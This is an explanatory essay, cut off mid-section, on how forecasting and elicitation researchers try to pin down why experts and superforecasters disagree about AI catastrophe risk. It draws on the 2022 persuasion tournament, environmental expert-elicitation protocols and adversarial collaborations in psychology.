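# Methods for locating the real cruxes in disagreements about AI catastrophe

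## The dispute and what it means to find its crux

Informed people disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse of civilization from which people never recover. Some put the chance at one in five or higher, while others who have read the same arguments put it at about one in a thousand. Forecasting researchers call people with high estimates "concerned" and people with very low ones "skeptics". These labels are rough. Many skeptics find a 1% risk alarming, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider public debate as a contest among many factions rather than two.

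The fullest early measurement of the gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction through AI. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with a top record on short-term questions, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Individuals can differ much more than these medians do. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed up the tournament with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports starting medians of 25% and 0.1% for the two camps, a factor of 250.

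### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. The superforecasters got their title from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier contest with thousands of volunteers. The project's leaders gave it each year to the most accurate 2% of volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

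Neither group was a random sample. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, called the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the exercise in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The effective altruism movement takes AI risk seriously, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert medians may therefore be higher than those of AI researchers at large.

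Forecasting went through four stages. Participants first gave forecasts privately. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organizers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had concluded and could revise once more. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

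Paying people to be right about 2100 is awkward, since nobody will collect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The organizers therefore used several kinds of reward:

- For short-run questions they set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030.
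- For long-run questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards a participant for predicting what superforecasters and experts will say. Participants also gave their own, unrewarded opinions, and the main published figures rest on those.
- For persuasion they paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations teammates had voted most useful.

Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support, although it sounds circular. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions in three groups. The group that had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the group with no incentive. Nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

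Hadshar and the institute reported the medians below. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. "Extinction" means a human population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
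| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Claims that experts and superforecasters are "close" or "far apart" on extinction need to specify whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times theirs for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger for 2100 (2.6 points) than for 2030 (0.02 points).

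The arguing didn't help much. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the original hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good numbers. The tournament's working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), reported "minimal convergence of beliefs". On AI extinction by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

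Even this modest movement is hard to interpret. Karger acknowledged that the experts might have been responding to news about growing attention to AI safety rather than to the debate. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the experts who left differed from those who stayed, the median could also have moved without anyone changing their mind.

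The format may be partly to blame. In the same discussion, one participant doubted that comment threads could handle arguments this complicated and wished for calls. Another recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Karger, who read the debates as they ran, remembered experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Those exchanges made no progress. Others were excellent, and people revised their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

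Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical estimates, around 0.004% by 2100, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts. This narrows the possible explanations for their disagreement, because it shows that the experts did not give high estimates for every kind of extinction. The groups agreed on risks for which a geological record offers a base rate (how often such events have happened before) and disagreed on risks without one.

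### Probabilities, conditional forecasts and calibration

A probability, in this setting, is a number for how strongly someone expects an event. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event on the supposition that another happens. The two have to fit together, and a worked example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how. A concerned person gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance. Some question will have an answer by 2030, and this person thinks "yes" has a 20% chance. If the answer is yes, their forecast of catastrophe will drop to 6.2%; if no, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighting each conditional forecast by the chance of its answer gives back the original number:

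(20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%) = 25%

Nobody can therefore coherently expect to become more worried on average, because anyone who did should already be more worried. But a person can expect their estimate to move some distance in one direction or the other. Here it has a 20% chance of falling 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising 4.7, so the expected size of the move is about 7.5 points.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and lower probabilities take more. If a hundred independent events each have a 3% chance, about three should happen, but if each has a 0.38% chance, usually none will. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event, and no one can score forecasts of it in time for the scores to be useful.

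Track records are therefore less useful than one would like. Superforecasters earned theirs on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and Karger noted that most evidence on how to forecast concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%. The institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-run questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

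### Three meanings of "crux"

In the broadest sense, a crux is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about the disputed issue. People also use the word in three narrower ways, and mixing them up causes problems.

The oldest of these is used in conversation. *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as another belief such that changing one's mind about it would also change one's mind a lot about the original. If a person thinks it is raining because they can see and feel the water, one crux is their belief that what they see and feel is reliable. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, built a technique on this idea. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter labeled "preliminary" in the center's handbook, describes the technique, in which two people who disagree look for one underlying statement that is a crux for both and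 argue about that instead.

Looking for a crux works best when a conclusion depends on one or two claims. Forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely do. Someone who puts the probability at 25% may have a dozen considerations in mind, each adding a few percentage points, and changing their mind about any one of them would not bring their estimate down to 0.1%. Their forecast is also a probability, so there is no yes-or-no conclusion to reverse.

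Forecasting researchers therefore treat cruxes as a matter of degree, and a question is a better crux the larger its expected update. To calculate this, they multiply how far each answer would move a person by how likely that person thinks the answer is, as in the 7.5-point example above. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the idea in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and drew from the interviews 75 questions that they could rank by how informative each one was.

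In the third usage, a crux is whatever event would change someone's mind most, however improbable it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a red flag and distinguish it from a crux. If the person at 25% can imagine an event that would move them to 95%, but gives it a one in a thousand chance, the expected move is about 0.14 points, less than a fiftieth of the move from the duller question. Red flags are useful because they show what someone would count as proof of danger, but they are poor guides to what will settle an argument. A skeptic and a concerned person can have the same red flag, but if the skeptic is sure the event will never happen, ten years without it won't change the skeptic's mind.

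### Four places where the disagreement might lie

There are at least four competing explanations for why the camps continue to disagree. Each suggests a different remedy, and so a different family of methods.

**Vague quantities.** Perhaps people are answering different questions, or mean different things by their numbers. Someone who says that AI risk is "high" may mean 2% or 40%. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI-caused extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. On this view, the solution is structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts and comparing them.

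The tournament's organizers spent roughly six months on definitions to address the worry about wording, but the gap remained. The worry about numbers has more support. The organizers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After the same people saw the probabilities of various rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Anchoring explains some of the drop. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates would probably shift less, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried the experiment on them.

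Opponents may understand each other well and still make no progress because neither has said in advance what evidence would count against them. Both then treat every new development as confirmation. The remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents do research together after agreeing on what evidence should change each side's mind. Morris, writing with the institute, later admitted that many of the tournament's short-run questions were no use for this purpose, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to them while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risk. If both groups make the same forecasts for 2030, the outcomes cannot show which group was right about 2100.

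A forecast of extinction from AI depends on several claims: that powerful AI arrives within the forecast period, that its goals go wrong, that people hand it control, and that it has the means to kill everyone. Two people may disagree about a claim that neither has stated. Argument maps, which diagram a conclusion with its premises and objections, are meant to expose such claims, as are some intelligence analysis techniques.

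The tournament's closing survey roughly tested one premise by asking participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labor in general had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming the premise reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to six, which leaves most of the gap for other premises to explain. The comparison is loose because only about two dozen AI experts answered and the survey did not specify that AI caused the extinction.

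People's estimates of AI risk may follow from a general sense of how fragile the world is, or of how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Tournament participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. This could reflect a difference in outlook, or the more ordinary belief that the risks are linked, for instance because better AI would make biological weapons easier to build. Karger did not think the tournament could distinguish between these explanations. If outlook is the main cause, better questions will help describe the disagreement more exactly but do little to shrink it.

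### Three tests of a method

These views can all be partly true, so when the camps fail to converge in an exercise, people can easily interpret the result as support for the explanation they already favor. A method for locating cruxes needs to pass three tests.

The tournament mostly fails to separate one cause of disagreement from another. The drop in the experts' risk estimates from 6% to 3% could reflect persuasion, news or dropout, and the design can't show how much each contributed. Its reciprocal scores have the same weakness. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risk estimates, which might be a sign of good judgment. But Hadshar noted that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. A stronger design would test each suspected cause separately,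 say by fixing a definition or granting a premise and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

**Do both sides accept the diagnosis?** It is easy to explain an opponent's view in a way that the opponent would reject. People concerned about AI catastrophe may say that skeptics have never absorbed the arguments, while skeptics may say that the concerned only talk to each other. As one safeguard, Morris proposes the ideological Turing test, in which a person must state the other side's case so well that its holders take it for their own. Outside analysts need a similar check. Research assistants read millions of words to summarize why people in the tournament disagreed, and Karger cautioned that the summaries reflect the researchers' understanding of the debate. Both sides can accept a diagnosis that is wrong, since people can be mistaken about their own reasons, but a diagnosis that half the participants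 reject is a weak basis for further work.

**When the crux is answered, do people change their minds as they said they would?** A conditional forecast is a prediction about oneself, and people may be bad at those. The person in the worked example has in effect promised to go from 25% to 6.2% if the answer is yes. Once it is, they may say that the question was badly worded or that it mattered less than they had thought. They may also have an innocent reason not to move as promised, because other news over the intervening years may have pushed their forecast the other way. A fair check therefore compares forecasts made right before and right after the answer arrives, across many people and many questions. Morris described plans to ask tournament participants to update their long-run forecasts in light of how the short-run questions turned out. This is the slowest of the three tests to run,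 because someone has to wait for the answers and then go back to the forecasters.

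## Structured elicitation in environmental science

Environmental agencies often have to make decisions about fisheries, toxic chemicals and sea walls before they have complete data, so they ask experts to estimate what nobody has measured. The researchers who design these exercises, called elicitors, think much of the agreement and disagreement in ordinary expert discussion is illusory, because people attach different meanings to the same vague word and because the first or most confident speaker sways everyone else's estimates. So they ask each expert separately for numerical answers to a precisely worded question.

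Environmental scientists have good reason to distrust words for probability. In 1997 Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the executive committee of a US government science advisory board what probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "not likely" in guidelines on cancer-causing chemicals. Morgan (2003) reports in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* that the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000, and that one member's "likely" overlapped with another's "not likely". The committee could have agreed unanimously that a chemical was "likely" to cause cancer while holding very different beliefs about the danger.

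Numerical estimates don't help if people are answering different questions. Morgan's example is the price of gas in 2010, which could be wholesale or retail, regular or high octane, American or Dutch. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter Morgan co-wrote for the US Climate Change Science Program, warns that differences in how experts interpret a question can matter at least as much as the technique used to elicit their probabilities. It advises testing and rewriting questions before the real interviews, a process that typically takes months.

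### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is one of the best documented procedures. It grew out of Australian government requests for better judgments about biosecurity. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend recruiting ten to twenty people who are as varied as possible. Participants mainly need to understand the questions, since age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of good judgment.

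In the investigate step, each expert researches the questions without talking to the other participants and answers in private under a codename. For a quantity, such as the number of starfish on a reef, the question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your two bounds?

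The order of the questions matters because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and set their bounds too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the value could turn out very low or very high.

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, their intervals aren't directly comparable. One may have given a range they are 50% sure of and another a range they are 90% sure of. An analyst therefore stretches or shrinks each interval to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the bounds, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, the new bounds are:

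lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, with bounds of 20 and 70 at 50% confidence. Rescaling the interval to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/50, or 1.6. The lower bound becomes 40 − (20 × 1.6) = 8, and the upper bound becomes 40 + (30 × 1.6) = 88.

The guide has experts state their own confidence levels, instead of all giving an 80% interval, because an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they had to do this. Rescaling the intervals to 80% is crude, since it assumes that an interval widens in proportion to confidence. Experts therefore see their rescaled bounds and can change them in the second round.

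For the probability of a single event, participants give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The protocol omits the fourth part because people find it confusing to say how confident they are in a probability. A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 would take this shorter form.

The discuss step begins when everyone receives a graph of the group's answers, labeled by codename. A facilitator asks people at the high and low ends to explain their answers, clears up differences in how they read the question, and prompts them to consider what could make the answer much higher or lower. The group does not have to reach a consensus. In the estimate step, each expert answers again in private. The analyst then aggregates the answers, usually by taking separate unweighted averages of the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds.

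In one example from the guide, a group predicted the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts expected 0.5 or fewer per survey tow, but the exception raised the average to 10.16. Almost all of the group's apparent disagreement came from that single answer. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

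### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

IDEA is a modified form of the older Delphi method. In a Delphi study, participants give estimates with reasons, see what others wrote, and revise over several rounds, in the hope of reaching a consensus. IDEA has one round of discussion and combines the estimates arithmetically. This difference is important for explaining a disagreement. If a procedure encourages people to converge, some will give way because they are tired or outnumbered, and their final answers will no longer show what they believe.

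The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another way to combine experts' judgments, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. In his "classical model", experts state three values for each quantity, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do this both for the questions of interest and for calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For one calibration question, glaciologists estimated how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in a particular year.

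Each expert then gets two scores, the first for statistical accuracy. With 16 calibration questions, an accurate expert should see about one true answer fall below their 5% value, about one above their 95% value, and about seven in each of the two bands between. The score is the probability, from a statistical test, that an accurate expert would miss this pattern by chance at least as badly as this expert did. Someone whose 90% intervals missed eight of the 16 answers, four on each side, would score roughly 0.001. The second score is for informativeness and rewards narrow intervals, since anyone can capture the truth by giving very wide ones.

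The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. Because of this cutoff, experts can maximize their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of the model ranging from volcanic eruptions to aviation safety, and describe a cross-validation of 33 professional studies conducted after 2006. Cross-validation computes the weights from some of the calibration questions and tests them on the rest. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports that performance weights have beaten equal weights on both accuracy and informativeness in such tests. However, Cooke is an author of both papers, and CCSP notes that other decision scientists doubt that such weighting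 is advisable. The tests also show only that good performance on some calibration questions carries over to similar ones. It is much harder to tell whether it carries over to questions about sea level in 2300 or AI in 2100.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the full protocol on 14 reef questions that monitoring programs would answer within months. The topics included coral bleaching, the commercial catch of coral trout, river discharge and wind speed. Of 305 people invited, 76 completed the first round. The researchers divided them at random into eight groups, and 58 finished the second round. A change in how turtle strandings were recorded spoiled one question, leaving 13 to score.

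Groups were more accurate than individuals. On an error scale where zero is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After discussion, these scores improved to 0.035 and 0.027. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% of the time after it, even though the intervals did not get wider.

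Of the 44 people who changed their best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall, but the typical participant revised only three of 13 guesses. When a group's average best guess changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time, which is about chance. The study had no comparison group that revised without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The experiment did trace some of the disagreement to the wording of the questions. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two of the 14 were still ambiguous and produced widely scattered answers, so the facilitator clarified them before the second round. The largest individual improvements usually came from clearing up such misunderstandings. On the starfish question, one participant withdrew an estimate of 60 as a mistake and replaced it with 0.6.

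Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants as experts. The clearest difference was between men and women. Men's 80% intervals contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%, though women's intervals were also somewhat wider. Participants nevertheless named more than twice as many men as women when asked to recommend experts. Disputes over who the real experts are, which are common in arguments about AI, may therefore do little to establish whose forecasts to trust.

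Eighteen people dropped out between rounds, but their first-round answers had been about as accurate as everyone else's, so their departure probably doesn't explain the improvement. By contrast, dropout could explain some of the movement in the 2022 AI tournament.

These results come from favorable conditions. Reef monitoring has years of past data, the questions resolved within months, and the experts broadly agreed on how the system works. Averaging helps most when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out, and much less when everyone shares the same error or the group is split between two opposed theories, of which at most one is right.

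### What happened with the ice sheets

The long-term behavior of ice sheets is a closer match to the AI case, because nobody will be able to check the forecasts for decades and the available models leave out important processes. In 2018 Bamber and colleagues brought 13 experts to a workshop in Washington and nine to another near London. Over two days, the experts estimated how much the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They gave estimates for two temperature paths, one leveling off at 2°C above preindustrial levels and the other at 5°C.

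The experts discussed the questions as a group before answering them in private. The next day they saw provisional combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. Two people, ten percent of the small panel, had still misread something important. One used different definitions of the physical processes and the other misinterpreted the baseline, so the researchers removed the affected answers. Specialists can apparently misread even carefully prepared questions, which is a reason to check for misunderstandings before looking for deeper causes of disagreement.

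For 5°C of warming, the combined forecast for sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 had a median of 51 cm and a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. An earlier elicitation in 2012 asked different questions, so the two can't be compared exactly, but Bamber and colleagues concluded that uncertainty had grown in the six years between them. They attribute this partly to research that had found new ways for ice to collapse. More evidence may not narrow a range of forecasts, at least at first, if it shows that the problem is more complicated than people thought.

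The workshop experts also judged what had caused the recent acceleration in ice loss. On Greenland, 18 of the 22 thought the cause was largely or entirely external, such as a warming climate. On West Antarctica, seven favored natural variability within the system, seven put more weight on external causes, and eight weighted the two equally. Opinion had been divided in 2012 as well. The experts had precise definitions, a shared literature and two days together, so vague wording probably doesn't explain the split over West Antarctica. They seem to have had different views of how the ice sheet works.

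The follow-up, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022), found that the main sources of uncertainty for this century were surface melting in Greenland and how well Antarctica's floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. This is close to what a search for cruxes should produce, since glaciologists can study ice shelves.

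The elicitation also uncovered disagreement about how the processes depended on each other, which is easy to miss. The experts had to say, for instance, how likely a very high value for melting was if the flow of ice into the sea was also very high. Including these dependencies raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The effect can be far larger for rare events. Suppose two people each give two events a 5% chance, and a disaster requires both. If one person thinks the events are independent, they should put the chance of disaster at 0.25%. If the other thinks the first event makes the second 50% likely, they should put it at 2.5%. An interviewer who asked only about the chance of each event would not find out why their estimates of disaster differ tenfold.

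### How averages hide camps

A combined forecast can conceal the disagreement that an investigator wants to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned and skeptical participants started with median forecasts of 25% and 0.1%. The ordinary average of these is about 12.6%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.6%. The two averages differ by a factor of about eight, and neither represents what a typical member of either group believes.

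Averaging the ends of experts' intervals, as IDEA usually does, can hide a split in the panel. If half of the panel expects a value between 0 and 10 and the other half expects one between 90 and 100, the average interval runs from 45 to 55. It is as narrow as each person's own interval but contains only values that nobody expects. Bamber and colleagues warn against this method because it can produce very overconfident results. They instead average the experts' whole probability distributions, which in this example would leave two separate peaks. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge in their guide that averaging interval ends did poorly in large validation studies, but they keep it as the default for now because it is quick and participants understand it. Even when whole distributions are averaged, a reader who sees only a median and a range may not learn about the two peaks.

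Performance weighting can also hide a camp by giving its members no weight. Only eight of the 22 ice-sheet experts passed the accuracy cutoff and counted toward the main forecast. The cutoff with the best combined score would have left just two, but the researchers chose a looser one so that both workshops would be well represented. In an earlier trial with nine experts, equal weighting produced an average ice-sheet contribution of 61.5 cm, while performance weighting, which relied on two of them, produced 33.5 cm. Performance weighting may well have improved the estimate, but it settled the disagreement by excluding the other seven experts, without showing why they had expected more.

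For AI, such weights would depend heavily on the choice of calibration questions. Superforecasters might do better on questions about elections and wars, and AI experts on questions about machine learning. Scoring of the 2022 tournament found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, so neither would necessarily score well. Each group could reasonably object to a test designed by the other.

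Elicitors have a good answer to the complaint about averages, because they don't have to publish only the average. For a study published in 1995, Morgan and his colleague David Keith interviewed climate scientists separately and asked them, among other things, how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Morgan later charted each expert's answer as a distribution, side by side with the others, showing its extremes, middle half, mean and median. Readers can see from the chart whether a wide overall range comes from individual experts being unsure or from confident experts contradicting each other.

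CCSP explains this choice on the grounds that a lone outlier may be right and everyone else wrong, so a panel of experts can't be treated as a random sample for estimating a true value. It is often better to work out what each expert's view would imply for a decision and whether the differences matter, because experts who seem far apart would sometimes support the same policy. Separate answers can also reveal camps that a consensus statement would hide. When the economist William Nordhaus asked experts in 1994 about the damage from climate change, he found a systematic divide between natural and social scientists. The IDEA guide likewise recommends publishing individual second-round estimates beside the average.

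This reply is convincing about the averages but weaker at explaining why people disagree. Individual distributions show that two camps exist, and written reasons offer clues, but an expert who lists five reasons for a forecast of 20% hasn't said which matters most or what the forecast would be without it. Some experts may not have a stable number to begin with. Millner, Calel and colleagues point out in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?* that standard methods assume subjective probabilities can capture what experts know. That assumption looks especially doubtful for human extinction from AI, given how easily the public's answers shifted in the tournament organizers' experiment.

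One elicitation technique gets closer to the causes of disagreement by asking experts what probability they expect to give in five years, once more data are in. An expert who expects to stay at 20% whatever happens evidently doesn't think the coming data bear on the question, while one who might move to 5% or 50% does. CCSP cites Morgan and Keith's interviews as evidence that such questions are workable, but adds that most people find them hard and that they are best kept for specialists. Forecasting researchers later built conditional trees for AI risk to ask something similar about specific events. The interviews don't get opponents to agree on what would prove either of them wrong, which ecologists and psychologists have tried to do through adversarial collaboration.

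## Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree usually argue in print, trading critiques and replies. In 2003 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained that these exchanges produced a lot of bad feeling and little progress, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025). He wanted opponents to design and run studies together instead, which he called adversarial collaboration. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark are among its main advocates.

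*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) argues that disputes last because each side designs its own tests. In its account, researchers choose settings and measures that suit their theory, and when a rival lab gets a different result, they find fault with its methods. The paper argues that reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, don't fix this, because a team can preregister a test that its opponents would consider unfair.

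Advocates of adversarial collaboration want opponents to restate each other's positions accurately, agree on a test before anyone sees the results, and publish together whatever the results are. They usually also want a neutral arbiter. Ceci and colleagues, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, add that each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. A conclusion that survives testing by both sides deserves more confidence than one tested only by its supporters.

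### The protocol

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) made eight suggestions for adversarial collaboration. They arrived at these by revising a protocol of Kahneman's after some mishaps in their own project.

1. Before writing a critique, consider offering the opponent a joint study. If the differences run deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
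2. Agree on an initial study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records all this.
3. If the dispute involves unpublished data, include a replication that both sides accept.
4. Assume that the initial study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more experiment afterward.
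5. Commit to a joint article. Where disagreement remains, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly and to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn the journal's editors that major revisions may be impossible.

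The second suggestion is the most useful for finding cruxes. It requires people to say what would change their views before they know the answer, and it leaves a record to check when they later misremember in their own favor. The fourth allows for people thinking of good objections only after they see a result they dislike.

Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. Four months later, an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had told them it was not new. Locke had published a similar project in 1988 with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

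### A dispute about goals

Latham and Erez had both studied whether people commit more to a goal, and perform better, if they help to set it. Latham's experiments suggested that participation made little difference, while Erez's suggested that it mattered. With Locke as mediator, they went through each other's studies looking for anything that might explain the different results.

Christopher Castille, in a column for SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists the differences found between Erez's and Latham's experiments. Erez's participants had discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's had dealt with one supervisor or experimenter. Erez worked in Israel and Latham in the United States and Canada. Half of Erez's subjects had already chosen their own goals before the experimenter gave them new ones. Latham's experimenters thanked participants and described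 the goal as difficult but attainable, while Erez's told them only what score to reach and how long they had. The published articles had left out some of these details.

Latham and Erez then designed four experiments together. They concluded that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one if the experimenter "tells and sells" it, presenting it supportively instead of just announcing it. The other differences had little or no effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance. The conflict most likely arose because Erez had compared participation with a curt order, while Latham had compared it with a friendly request.

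Neither could have named this crux at the start, because neither knew that the instructions differed. They found it by comparing procedures in detail, which a debate about the theory of motivation would probably not have led them to do. They still didn't agree on everything, and they wrote separate commentaries.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman later used the method on one of his own best-known findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well past $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth looked for an explanation that fitted both results, with Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part.

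In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) began with how the studies had measured happiness. The 2010 study used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about people's feelings the day before. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Kahneman accepted that this was the better measure, and Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was real and should appear somewhere in the smartphone data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority.

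The reanalysis seemed to confirm the guess. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, the slope was steeper above $100,000 than below it.

They also explained how each study had gone wrong. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score on Gallup's questions about positive feelings, so the survey could be used to identify miserable people but not to distinguish contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked only at averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out.

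This resolution may be wrong. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the collaborators had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and adjusted it for inflation, rather than estimating it from Killingsworth's data. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend did not clearly fit better than a straight line. If happiness flattened at all among the unhappy, it did so only above $200,000, where there were few people to measure. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also argued for a plateau at around $200,000.

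The effect's exact shape is hard to determine because the effect is small: median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Former opponents also have a reason to like an explanation in which both were partly right. Their agreement is some evidence that they have found the crux, but outsiders still need to check it.

### Linda the bank teller

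The 2001 project ended with less agreement. It concerned a fictional woman named Linda, whom Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described as an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect.

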